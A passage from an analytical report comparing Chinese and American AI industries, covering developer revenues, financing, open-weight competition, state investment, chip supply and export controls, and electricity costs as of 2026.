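The formula values AI by the wages it could save, so it misses work that nobody was paid to do. China had 88 million self-employed businesses at the end of 2023, about half of them in wholesale and retail trade. Most can't afford a lawyer, a designer or a full-time bookkeeper, but many might pay a little for software that does some of each job. If every one of them spent 50 yuan (about $7) a month, AI companies would earn roughly $7.3 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of the $97 billion in the table, and many owners would probably use a free chatbot instead.

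Larger companies could also use AI for work that was never worth paying a person to do, such as reading every customer complaint instead of a sample, or translating a whole catalogue into 20 languages. Cheaper work can also create new demand. If AI halves the cost of designing a product, a firm may design three times as many and spend more on design than before. Low Chinese wages limit AI companies' revenue from this extra work less, because its value depends on what it earns the firm rather than on the salary it replaces. But weak household demand in China would limit sales of the extra products.

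In other ways, the formula overestimates what this work is worth to AI companies. It assumes that employers turn every hour AI saves into money, and it ignores the cost of installing the software and checking its output. It also holds wages fixed. If AI made accountants easier to replace, their pay might fall, and each accountant's work would be worth less to an AI company.

Robots could change the comparison most, because China pays far more people to do physical work. By the same method, total pay in Chinese manufacturing is about $1.62 trillion, as much as in the four knowledge sectors combined. Total pay in Chinese construction is about $670 billion, compared with roughly $420 billion for American construction and mining workers. AI that could do much of this work would have a larger market in China than the office figures imply, and in construction that market might be larger than the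 American one. Model developers might receive only a small part of the money, because factories would also have to pay for the robots' motors, batteries and repairs.

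## Whether Chinese AI companies can earn and raise enough money

Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much as American ones, though judging by office workers' pay alone, they might earn a quarter to a half as much. By the summer of 2026, China's main model developers had a combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $10.7 billion, compared with about $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap in investment is smaller, with Chinese companies expecting to spend about $139 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2026, or 17% of the American figure of about $800 billion. They can afford this only because of loans, share sales and profits from other businesses.

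### Rhodium's study

These figures come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026. It covers 13 companies in four groups: the internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom operators; the model developers Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. Rhodium Group describes all 13 as listed, although Huawei is not.

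The estimate of capital expenditure relies on the companies' own spending plans, which imply that Chinese AI investment will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and reach $193 billion in 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the biggest contributor to growth in 2026 but is not among the 13 companies in the sample, so the total seems to include companies outside it.

The revenue figures cover a different list of companies. iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) includes Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and the video platform Kuaishou, with figures from different months between March and August. Only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are on both lists, so dividing the $10.7 billion by the $139 billion would be a poor measure of whether the investment is paying off.

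The table combines figures from iFeng, China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of serving customers, but not research costs.

| | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $21 | about 65% |
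| OpenAI | $40 billion | $34 | 39% (first quarter) |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | $46 | 26% (first half) |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | $50 | – |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – | 18% (first half) |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $163 | about 45% |

DeepSeek's annualised revenue depends heavily on the month used to calculate it. The company earned 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). An annual rate of $500 million means about $42 million a month, more than half of what DeepSeek earned in those seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimated its annualised revenue at about $1 billion in September, which would cut the valuation multiple to about 74.

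Estimates of total annual revenue also differ. Epoch AI's total is about $11 billion for six companies, excluding Kuaishou, while Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) gives almost $13 billion as of August. The sources disagree about what the ByteDance and Alibaba figures cover. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* says they include cloud computing and related businesses, while 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* says they mainly cover paid access to models. By any of these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn 8 to 10 times as much as the Chinese developers.

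The comparison leaves out Google on the American side and most of what AI earns indirectly on the Chinese side. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $7.3 billion, which is three times the figure in the table. Tencent is missing, though it credits AI with helping to raise its quarterly advertising revenue by 22%, to 43.6 billion yuan. ByteDance gains from AI-generated micro-dramas, whose makers advertise on its platforms. One insider said they spent as much as 120 million yuan a day at the peak.

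### Cash, loans and share sales

Big technology companies in both countries are running short of spare cash. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods. The 2026 figures cover only six months, but they are far below even half of the 2025 totals.

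The American companies have covered the shortfall mainly with long-term bonds. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion in 2025 to $163 billion in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies hardly use bonds for AI. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September. Banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and like data centres as collateral. Credit is also cheap in China. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five American companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

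Weak household demand affects Chinese AI budgets even if households don't buy AI subscriptions. Huxiu reports that 57% of the Chinese cloud giants' revenue in 2025 depended on domestic consumption, through shopping, entertainment and advertising. Profit in Alibaba's e-commerce business fell 44% in its 2026 financial year, mostly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Optimists about China point out that parent companies can pay for models out of their other profits, but this depends on those profits continuing.

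Independent developers have few assets that a bank would accept as collateral, so they sell shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised a combined 9 billion yuan or so from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private investors and the stock market in the first eight months of 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that Zhipu has since returned to investors twice, for about 27 billion yuan in July and $5 billion in September. Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and DeepSeek is preparing for one in Shanghai.

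This is a huge change for China but still modest by American standards. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. The change also leaves Chinese developers exposed to the stock market. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August, much faster than its revenue, and could fall as quickly. Even DeepSeek, which has not listed, grew on profits its parent hedge fund made from trading Chinese shares.

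American AI financing also has weak points. In February, investors ordered almost five dollars of bonds for every dollar the big technology companies offered; by July, they ordered less than two. OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of their customers. A loss of faith in AI would therefore hurt developers in both countries, though the Americans would have far more revenue to fall back on.

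### The price war and the cost of the next model

ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). The cuts left fewer mid-sized developers, although provincial support for rival firms may keep more competitors in the market than private money alone would. In May 2026 DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model.

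Even after price rises later in the year, most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, while Anthropic's strongest models cost $2 to $4. But Chinese prices vary a lot. According to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens in July cost $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable.

An AI company can charge low prices and still earn a high margin. DeepSeek runs its models so efficiently that it kept 82.9% of what customers paid for its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic's API margin is about the same.

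Zhipu's API margin rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026, despite the price war. Its overall gross margin fell from 41% to 26% over the same period because it moved away from installing custom systems for governments, banks and state-owned firms. That work had a margin of about 49%, and its share of revenue fell from 73.7% to 13.5%. Zhipu said the costs of delivering and maintaining such systems were hard to reduce, which limited the gains from growth.

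Paying to develop the next model is harder. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, and its gross profit was $20.8 million. But it spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same period, largely because it was renting more computing power for training. DeepSeek made a net loss of 715 million yuan in the first seven months of the year despite its margins. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more income to put toward such costs.

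### How open weights leak income

Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash shows how quickly an open-weight developer can lose customers to other companies running its model. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu released the weights and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach many models through one account. Other companies began serving it within hours. A day later, 12 companies were competing with Zhipu to serve the model. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu.

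According to 张's account of Epoch AI's analysis, Zhipu's share of GLM-5.3-Flash traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17% while Zhipu's own daily volume fell by 70%. The model was a success, but most of the benefit went to its users and to the other companies hosting it.

The launch discount may have exaggerated Zhipu's early share, but the pattern is similar for other models. On one day in September, EconoTimes reports, outside services handled about 75% of OpenRouter traffic for Zhipu's GLM-5 and 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If that were true of all sales, customers would be spending over $12 billion a year on DeepSeek's models, more than the six Chinese companies Epoch AI covers earn together, so the 8% more likely describes a narrower market such as OpenRouter.

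A Chinese AI company may earn nothing even when its model displaces an American one. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, which took business from Anthropic but may have earned Alibaba nothing.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 73% of tokens across its whole marketplace in the week of 9 November, up from 31% in early December 2025. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending, so a token from a closed model brought in, on average, roughly eight times as much as one from an open model.

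Chinese models handle much of the open-weight traffic. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine busiest models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud company. They help show how buyers choose when switching is easy, but they greatly overstate China's share of the world market.

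### Signs that revenue is not stuck

Chinese AI developers' combined revenue roughly tripled in eight months, from about $4 billion a year in December 2025 to almost $13 billion in August 2026, by Huxiu's figures. This growth suggests that low Chinese pay doesn't set a fixed ceiling on revenue. Zhipu's annualised API revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. The gap with American developers still widened in dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $45 billion in the spring to $65 billion by September, an increase larger than the annualised revenue of all the Chinese developers combined.

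Higher prices account for some of the growth. Zhipu doubled its average API price in 2026 while customers' token use rose more than 40-fold. Together, those changes would have raised revenue more than 80-fold, but it rose only about 20-fold, so the figures probably cover different periods or products. DeepSeek also raised its V4 Pro output price in August, from $0.87 to $3.96 per million tokens at peak times, and use did not fall noticeably.

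If May's 75% cut applied to output tokens, their price before the cut was $3.48, and DeepSeek's peak-time increase mostly reversed the cut. Growing use at higher prices does show that Chinese developers can charge more for a better product. It doesn't prove that customers are indifferent to price, because the models improved and AI agents began to use far more tokens per task.

Selling abroad is one way for Chinese AI companies to make up for how little customers pay at home. One estimate puts Chinese developers' overseas revenue above $2 billion a year, or about a sixth of their total revenue. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, and Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue from foreign users since late 2025. For Alibaba and Tencent, the share is only about 5–10%.

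Moonshot is also trying to charge the companies that host its model. It released Kimi K3 in July under a licence that requires companies selling access to models to sign a separate commercial agreement if their annual revenue is above $20 million. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for most firms to run themselves, which strengthens Moonshot's position. Zhipu has already signed revenue-sharing deals with several cloud companies, including one with Amazon for GLM-5.3, though it has not disclosed its share.

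Such licences may be hard to enforce. American copyright law usually requires a human author, so a court might decide that nobody owns the copyright in weights produced by automated training. K3's licence also exempts companies that use the model only internally. When the host is Chinese, a fee moves money from one Chinese company to another without adding to what customers pay.

### Singer's forecast, a year later

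In September 2025, a shortage of money looked like the main threat to AI Plus. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicted that the plan would fall short because private investors had lost confidence. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped by almost half in early 2025, and they raised $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest quarterly total in a decade.

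According to Singer, Internet Plus succeeded partly because payment and delivery apps already worked and needed money only to grow. AI takes months or years to fit into each hospital or factory, so it needs investors willing to wait. Without them, most projects would stall. Slow economic growth and local government debt would limit how much the government could help.

Funding recovered within months, so one bad half-year was a poor guide to the next. iFeng reports that equity investment in China's AI industry reached 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 21 August 2026. Venture capital was also too narrow a measure because it excludes stock-market listings and later share sales. AI was holding up better than other industries even before the recovery. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) shows that AI's share of Chinese venture capital had risen to 20.5% by 2024 while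 the total shrank.

Singer's point about patient money has held up better. If the 282 billion yuan includes the share sales by Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, those four companies took almost two-thirds of it, leaving the rest for chip designers, robot makers and companies fitting AI into hospitals and factories. Zhipu's retreat from custom installations suggests that this slow, specialised work is still hard to finance, since even a developer with plenty of new capital preferred to sell standard access to its models.

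### Three explanations for the revenue gap

Low wages in China, stronger competition because of open weights, and a shortage of chips could each hold down Chinese AI companies' revenue. Wage differences would explain a two- to fourfold revenue gap between American and Chinese developers. The actual gap is about tenfold, so other causes must account for a further factor of roughly 2.5 to 5. This estimate is crude because American developers also earn much of their revenue abroad.

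Foreign sales help separate the effect of Chinese salaries from the effect of competition. Chinese salaries don't affect what an American firm will pay, yet Chinese models are also cheap abroad, and open models earn little per token on OpenRouter. Competition, along with any difference in quality, must therefore explain much of the gap in API sales. The GLM-5.3-Flash case is the most direct evidence, because the developer lost most of the traffic while the model stayed the same.

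Open weights explain much less of the low revenue from consumer apps, since ordinary people don't download a huge model to avoid a subscription. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Free rivals and low household spending could both be keeping revenue low.

In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of people using MiniMax's apps paid for them, similar to the roughly 5% who paid for ChatGPT. But a standard plan for MiniMax's video generator cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus cost $20. The lower price fits the explanation that low pay limits what Chinese consumers spend, but MiniMax has many foreign users, so the comparison doesn't reliably show what Chinese consumers can afford.

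A shortage of chips would limit how many customers a developer can serve. aiproem's *How to understand China's LLMs as a business* cites off-the-record claims that ByteDance held back API sales because its own products had overloaded its systems. DeepSeek charges more at peak times, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

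However, scarce capacity should also let developers charge comfortable margins. DeepSeek does, but Zhipu kept only about a quarter of its API revenue. Customers also left Zhipu for cheaper hosts after GLM-5.3-Flash launched, so it seems to have lost them on price rather than turned them away. A chip shortage could still have contributed by preventing Zhipu from matching those prices. To settle the question, developers would have to publish how much demand they turn away, which none of these figures include.

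The evidence is therefore strongest that competition limits revenue from API sales, and weaker that low pay limits revenue from consumer subscriptions. Chips probably also matter, but their effect can't be measured from the revenue data.

### Whether the state could fill the gap

State funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. Some of this money reaches model developers indirectly. WireScreen (2026) traced a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, including the national pension fund, none of which is registered as a direct shareholder. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the industry's largest funding rounds.

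Most state money goes to hardware. Since 2023, guidance funds and other government investors have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Private investors supply most of the money for models and applications. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also finds the heaviest state support in semiconductors, and Rhodium Group expects this to continue even if Beijing invests more aggressively. Hardware attracts state money partly because officials want to replace foreign chips. Banks can also repossess servers if a borrower fails, whereas a laboratory's most valuable asset is its researchers, who can leave.

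Beijing could easily afford to keep a few laboratories in business. MiniMax's adjusted loss was $293 million for half a year, and DeepSeek lost about $107 million in seven months. China's $138 billion national venture fund could cover losses of that size for decades, although the losses will grow with each generation of models. Matching American investment would be far harder, because the difference in 2026 alone is about $660 billion, almost five times the size of the fund.

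Even so, China's economy could afford this sum. Huxiu reports that AI will account for 1.5–2% of all Chinese investment in 2027. If that corresponds to the projected $193 billion, spending $800 billion would take roughly 6–8%. China has put larger shares into housing, which contributed to a property crisis. Some of the financing for computing centres is already risky. In the first half of 2026, more than half of new computing-centre projects involved financial leasing, in which a company rents equipment from a lender, or sells its own equipment to the lender and rents it back. Fifteen leasing companies took losses when a Sichuan company that had raised money this way against its chips went bankrupt.

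Under the hypothetical growth rates used earlier, a tenth of the leaders' revenue would pay for models about 15 months behind the frontier, and investment at 17% of the American level would pay for models about a year behind. If Chinese developers could no longer raise enough money on the stock market, the state could probably keep them that close to the frontier. To bring them much closer, it would need to find several times as many advanced chips, as well as the money to pay for them.

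## Whether chips and electricity are the tighter limit

A Chinese developer with willing customers and investors still needs chips, which some analysts think China will run short of first. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, explains why his view has become gloomier. He used to think that China, which he calls an engineering state, was better placed to win in the long run than the United States, which he calls a lawyerly society. He saw compute as China's one giant constraint. If China learned to make leading chips or persuaded Washington to relax export controls, he thought, it would have almost every other advantage, including more electricity, more researchers and a better coordinated effort to spread AI through the economy. In a Stanford survey, 84% of Chinese people were also optimistic about AI,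 more than double the American share.

Wang now finds China's weaknesses daunting, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. American laboratories receive the newest chips, while Chinese laboratories scramble to rent or smuggle them. Beijing also wants Chinese laboratories to buy domestic chips, which he expects will take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He adds that technology founders fear the Communist Party and that the economy is "limp", with high unemployment and weak consumption, which is part of the demand argument.

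### Counting China's chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100 (H100e), an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip with half the H100's peak speed at 8-bit calculations counts as 0.5 H100e. The measure excludes memory and software. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, although it may be better than an H100 at inference.

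ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented by about the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Press reports, court cases and a simulation |
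| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Shipment figures |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres, tenders and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100e. One of its two methods starts with almost 300,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

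In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino works backwards from how much AI people use:

total chips = (chips busy with inference ÷ 0.55 + chips for training) ÷ 0.20

He estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation and other services keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If working inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them. For training, he scales up from the run DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and gets 128,000 more, for a total of about 559,000. He assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, being installed or in reserve. That implies China has acquired 2.8 million, the same as the count of chips.

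The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 20% is mostly a guess. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also can't show whether chips or customers are scarcer, since people can only use as much AI as the available chips can serve.

Another rough check is the Chinese industry ministry's figure for national AI capacity, which Particle.news' *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies* reports as 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 quintillion calculations a second. If these are 16-bit calculations, the total equals about 1.9 million H100s, each of which can do about a quadrillion a second. That is close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million excluding chips rented abroad. If they are 8-bit calculations, the total equals half as many H100s.

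### Five to one or seven to one

Wang says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while Guo and Xu's figures of 75% and 15% of the world total imply five times. Most of the difference could come from whether China's total includes rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million of 20 million H100 equivalents, which is five times China's 2.8 million. Without rented chips, but with Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure, China has about 2 million, and the five companies have seven times as much.

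Other sources, using different methods, also put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about seven to one. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* gives American firms 70% of world compute and Chinese firms 10%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* places 77.6% of the compute in known clusters in the United States and 10.8% in China, but *US vs China* says the underlying data cover only 10–20% of global cluster performance. Counting by ownership also gives different results from counting by location. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland is American only by ownership, and some American-owned chips serve Chinese customers.

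Wang is right that the gap is widening, though the exact ratio is less clear. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world's stock at the start of the year. Huawei will produce about 880,000. If the five American companies kept their 71% share and Huawei's output were China's only addition, the ratio would rise from five to one to about eight to one by the end of the year. If smuggling, renting and other Chinese chip makers added another 880,000, it would still be almost seven to one.

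### How China makes an AI chip

Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI assumes that the better of its two versions costs about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which is almost seven times as fast at 4-bit calculations. At those prices, the Huawei chip provides less than a third as many 4-bit calculations a second per dollar as the B300, but about the same memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, and it matters more than calculation speed for some kinds of inference. Huawei's software is also less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

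SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors. Export controls stop it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It therefore has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips.

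Defects make large chips especially expensive. In a simple model, the share of dies (the pieces of silicon in a chip) that work is *e*^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. If *D* is 0.3, about 14% of dies the size of those in Huawei's previous chip (6.65 square centimetres) would work, compared with 30% at the size used in the Ascend 950 (4 square centimetres). Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made them smaller. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC, and calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else.

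Even then, Huawei would lack the memory they need. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei is likely to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Only 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another 750,000 will use slower, ordinary memory. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The chips with ordinary memory are best at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. Slow memory is a bigger handicap when generating the answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory.

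If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in output would be roughly

lead in usable memory × lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

For 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or about 200. For 2028, Epoch AI projects 11 × 9, or about 100. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but as memory becomes less scarce, Huawei's weaker processors matter more. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, at most about a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

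Finally, thousands of chips have to work together. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has argued that China could use four or ten times as many chips because AI work can be split up. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that the total is not all that matters. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips with large systems. It already links 384 chips in one system and plans to link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. But all 72 Nvidia chips can exchange data at full speed at once, whereas distant chips in Huawei's largest system must share connections that can become congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

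A simpler problem with Huang's argument is that China does not have the extra chips. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. One laboratory could gather enough for a large training run, but others would have to go without.

### Limits set by Washington and Beijing

The October 2022 controls covered chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as quickly as the banned chips but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia switched to the H20. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for them. Washington lifted the requirement in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

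Much the same happened with the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, buyers had to screen remote users, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The chips therefore passed through the United States, which also allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff.

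Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason.

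About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters in a story carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, five times the quarter's licensed sales. But if the number is right, the stockpile has more computing power than all the foreign AI chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal imports.

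Beijing is therefore causing part of the shortage itself. It seems willing to hold back its AI developers for now so that Chinese chip makers have customers.

### Rented chips abroad and idle chips at home

Chinese companies can avoid US export limits and Chinese import limits by renting chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Nobody knows how much they rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100 chips, with the lower figure more likely. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another, not to the developers in China, so Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

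Washington has been closing this route. In May 2026 it issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences to buy advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November it issued a rule on remote access, which requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, with 90 days' grace for sales already under way (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It is too early to tell how much renting the rule will prevent. If it stopped all renting, China would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count.

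While developers were looking for chips abroad, many chips in China sat idle. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites an estimate that Chinese AI data centres used only 32% of their available chip-hours in the first half of 2024. Local governments and companies with no experience running data centres had rushed to buy chips, often putting them in small facilities far from customers. Some claimed to have 10,000-chip clusters that were actually spread over several cities, or that ran many small jobs because their operators couldn't make the chips work as one machine. Demand had also dipped because many firms had stopped training their own models and few people were using AI applications heavily yet.

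The government responded by stopping energy approvals for most new data centres outside eight designated hubs. Chips have since become much scarcer. By late October 2026, the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had about tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Idle capacity in a remote province does little to relieve that shortage if the chips are old or badly connected.

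### What cheap electricity can offset

By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the United States has added roughly 200. China is also building 39 nuclear power plants, while the United States is building none. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that China's reserve margin (its spare generating capacity above peak demand) has never fallen below 80%. It also reports that decades of underinvestment in the American grid could slow new data centres.

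Abundant power lets China tolerate inefficient chips, but only up to a point. The cost of a given amount of computing is roughly

hardware cost + electricity used × electricity price.

Suppose an American company spends $100 on hardware and $10 on electricity for some amount of computing. At Epoch AI's prices, the same calculations would need about $340 of Huawei hardware. If the Huawei chips used three times as much electricity at half the American price, the power would cost $15, for a total of $355 against $110. Even with free electricity, the total would be $340. Cheap power matters more for work limited by memory bandwidth, where Huawei and American hardware cost about the same. For that work, paying half as much for power would offset using twice as much.

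Electricity also cannot replace missing chips. To match the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is likely to make in 2026, Huawei would need about 46 million Ascend 950s, some 30 times its total output of AI chips. If each used one kilowatt, including cooling and networking, they would need 46 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. Much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their capacity, 46 gigawatts would be little more than a tenth of their output.

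The United States, by contrast, has plenty of chips but trouble getting power to them. One expert told TIME that the United States competes less well on energy than on any other major input into AI. If new American data centres have to wait years for a grid connection, some chips will sit unused, and the gap in usable compute will be smaller than the gap in chip sales. More efficient chips ease the problem, and Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. For now, electricity limits the United States more than it drives growth in China, though that would change if China could get many more chips.

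### Whether the controls backfire

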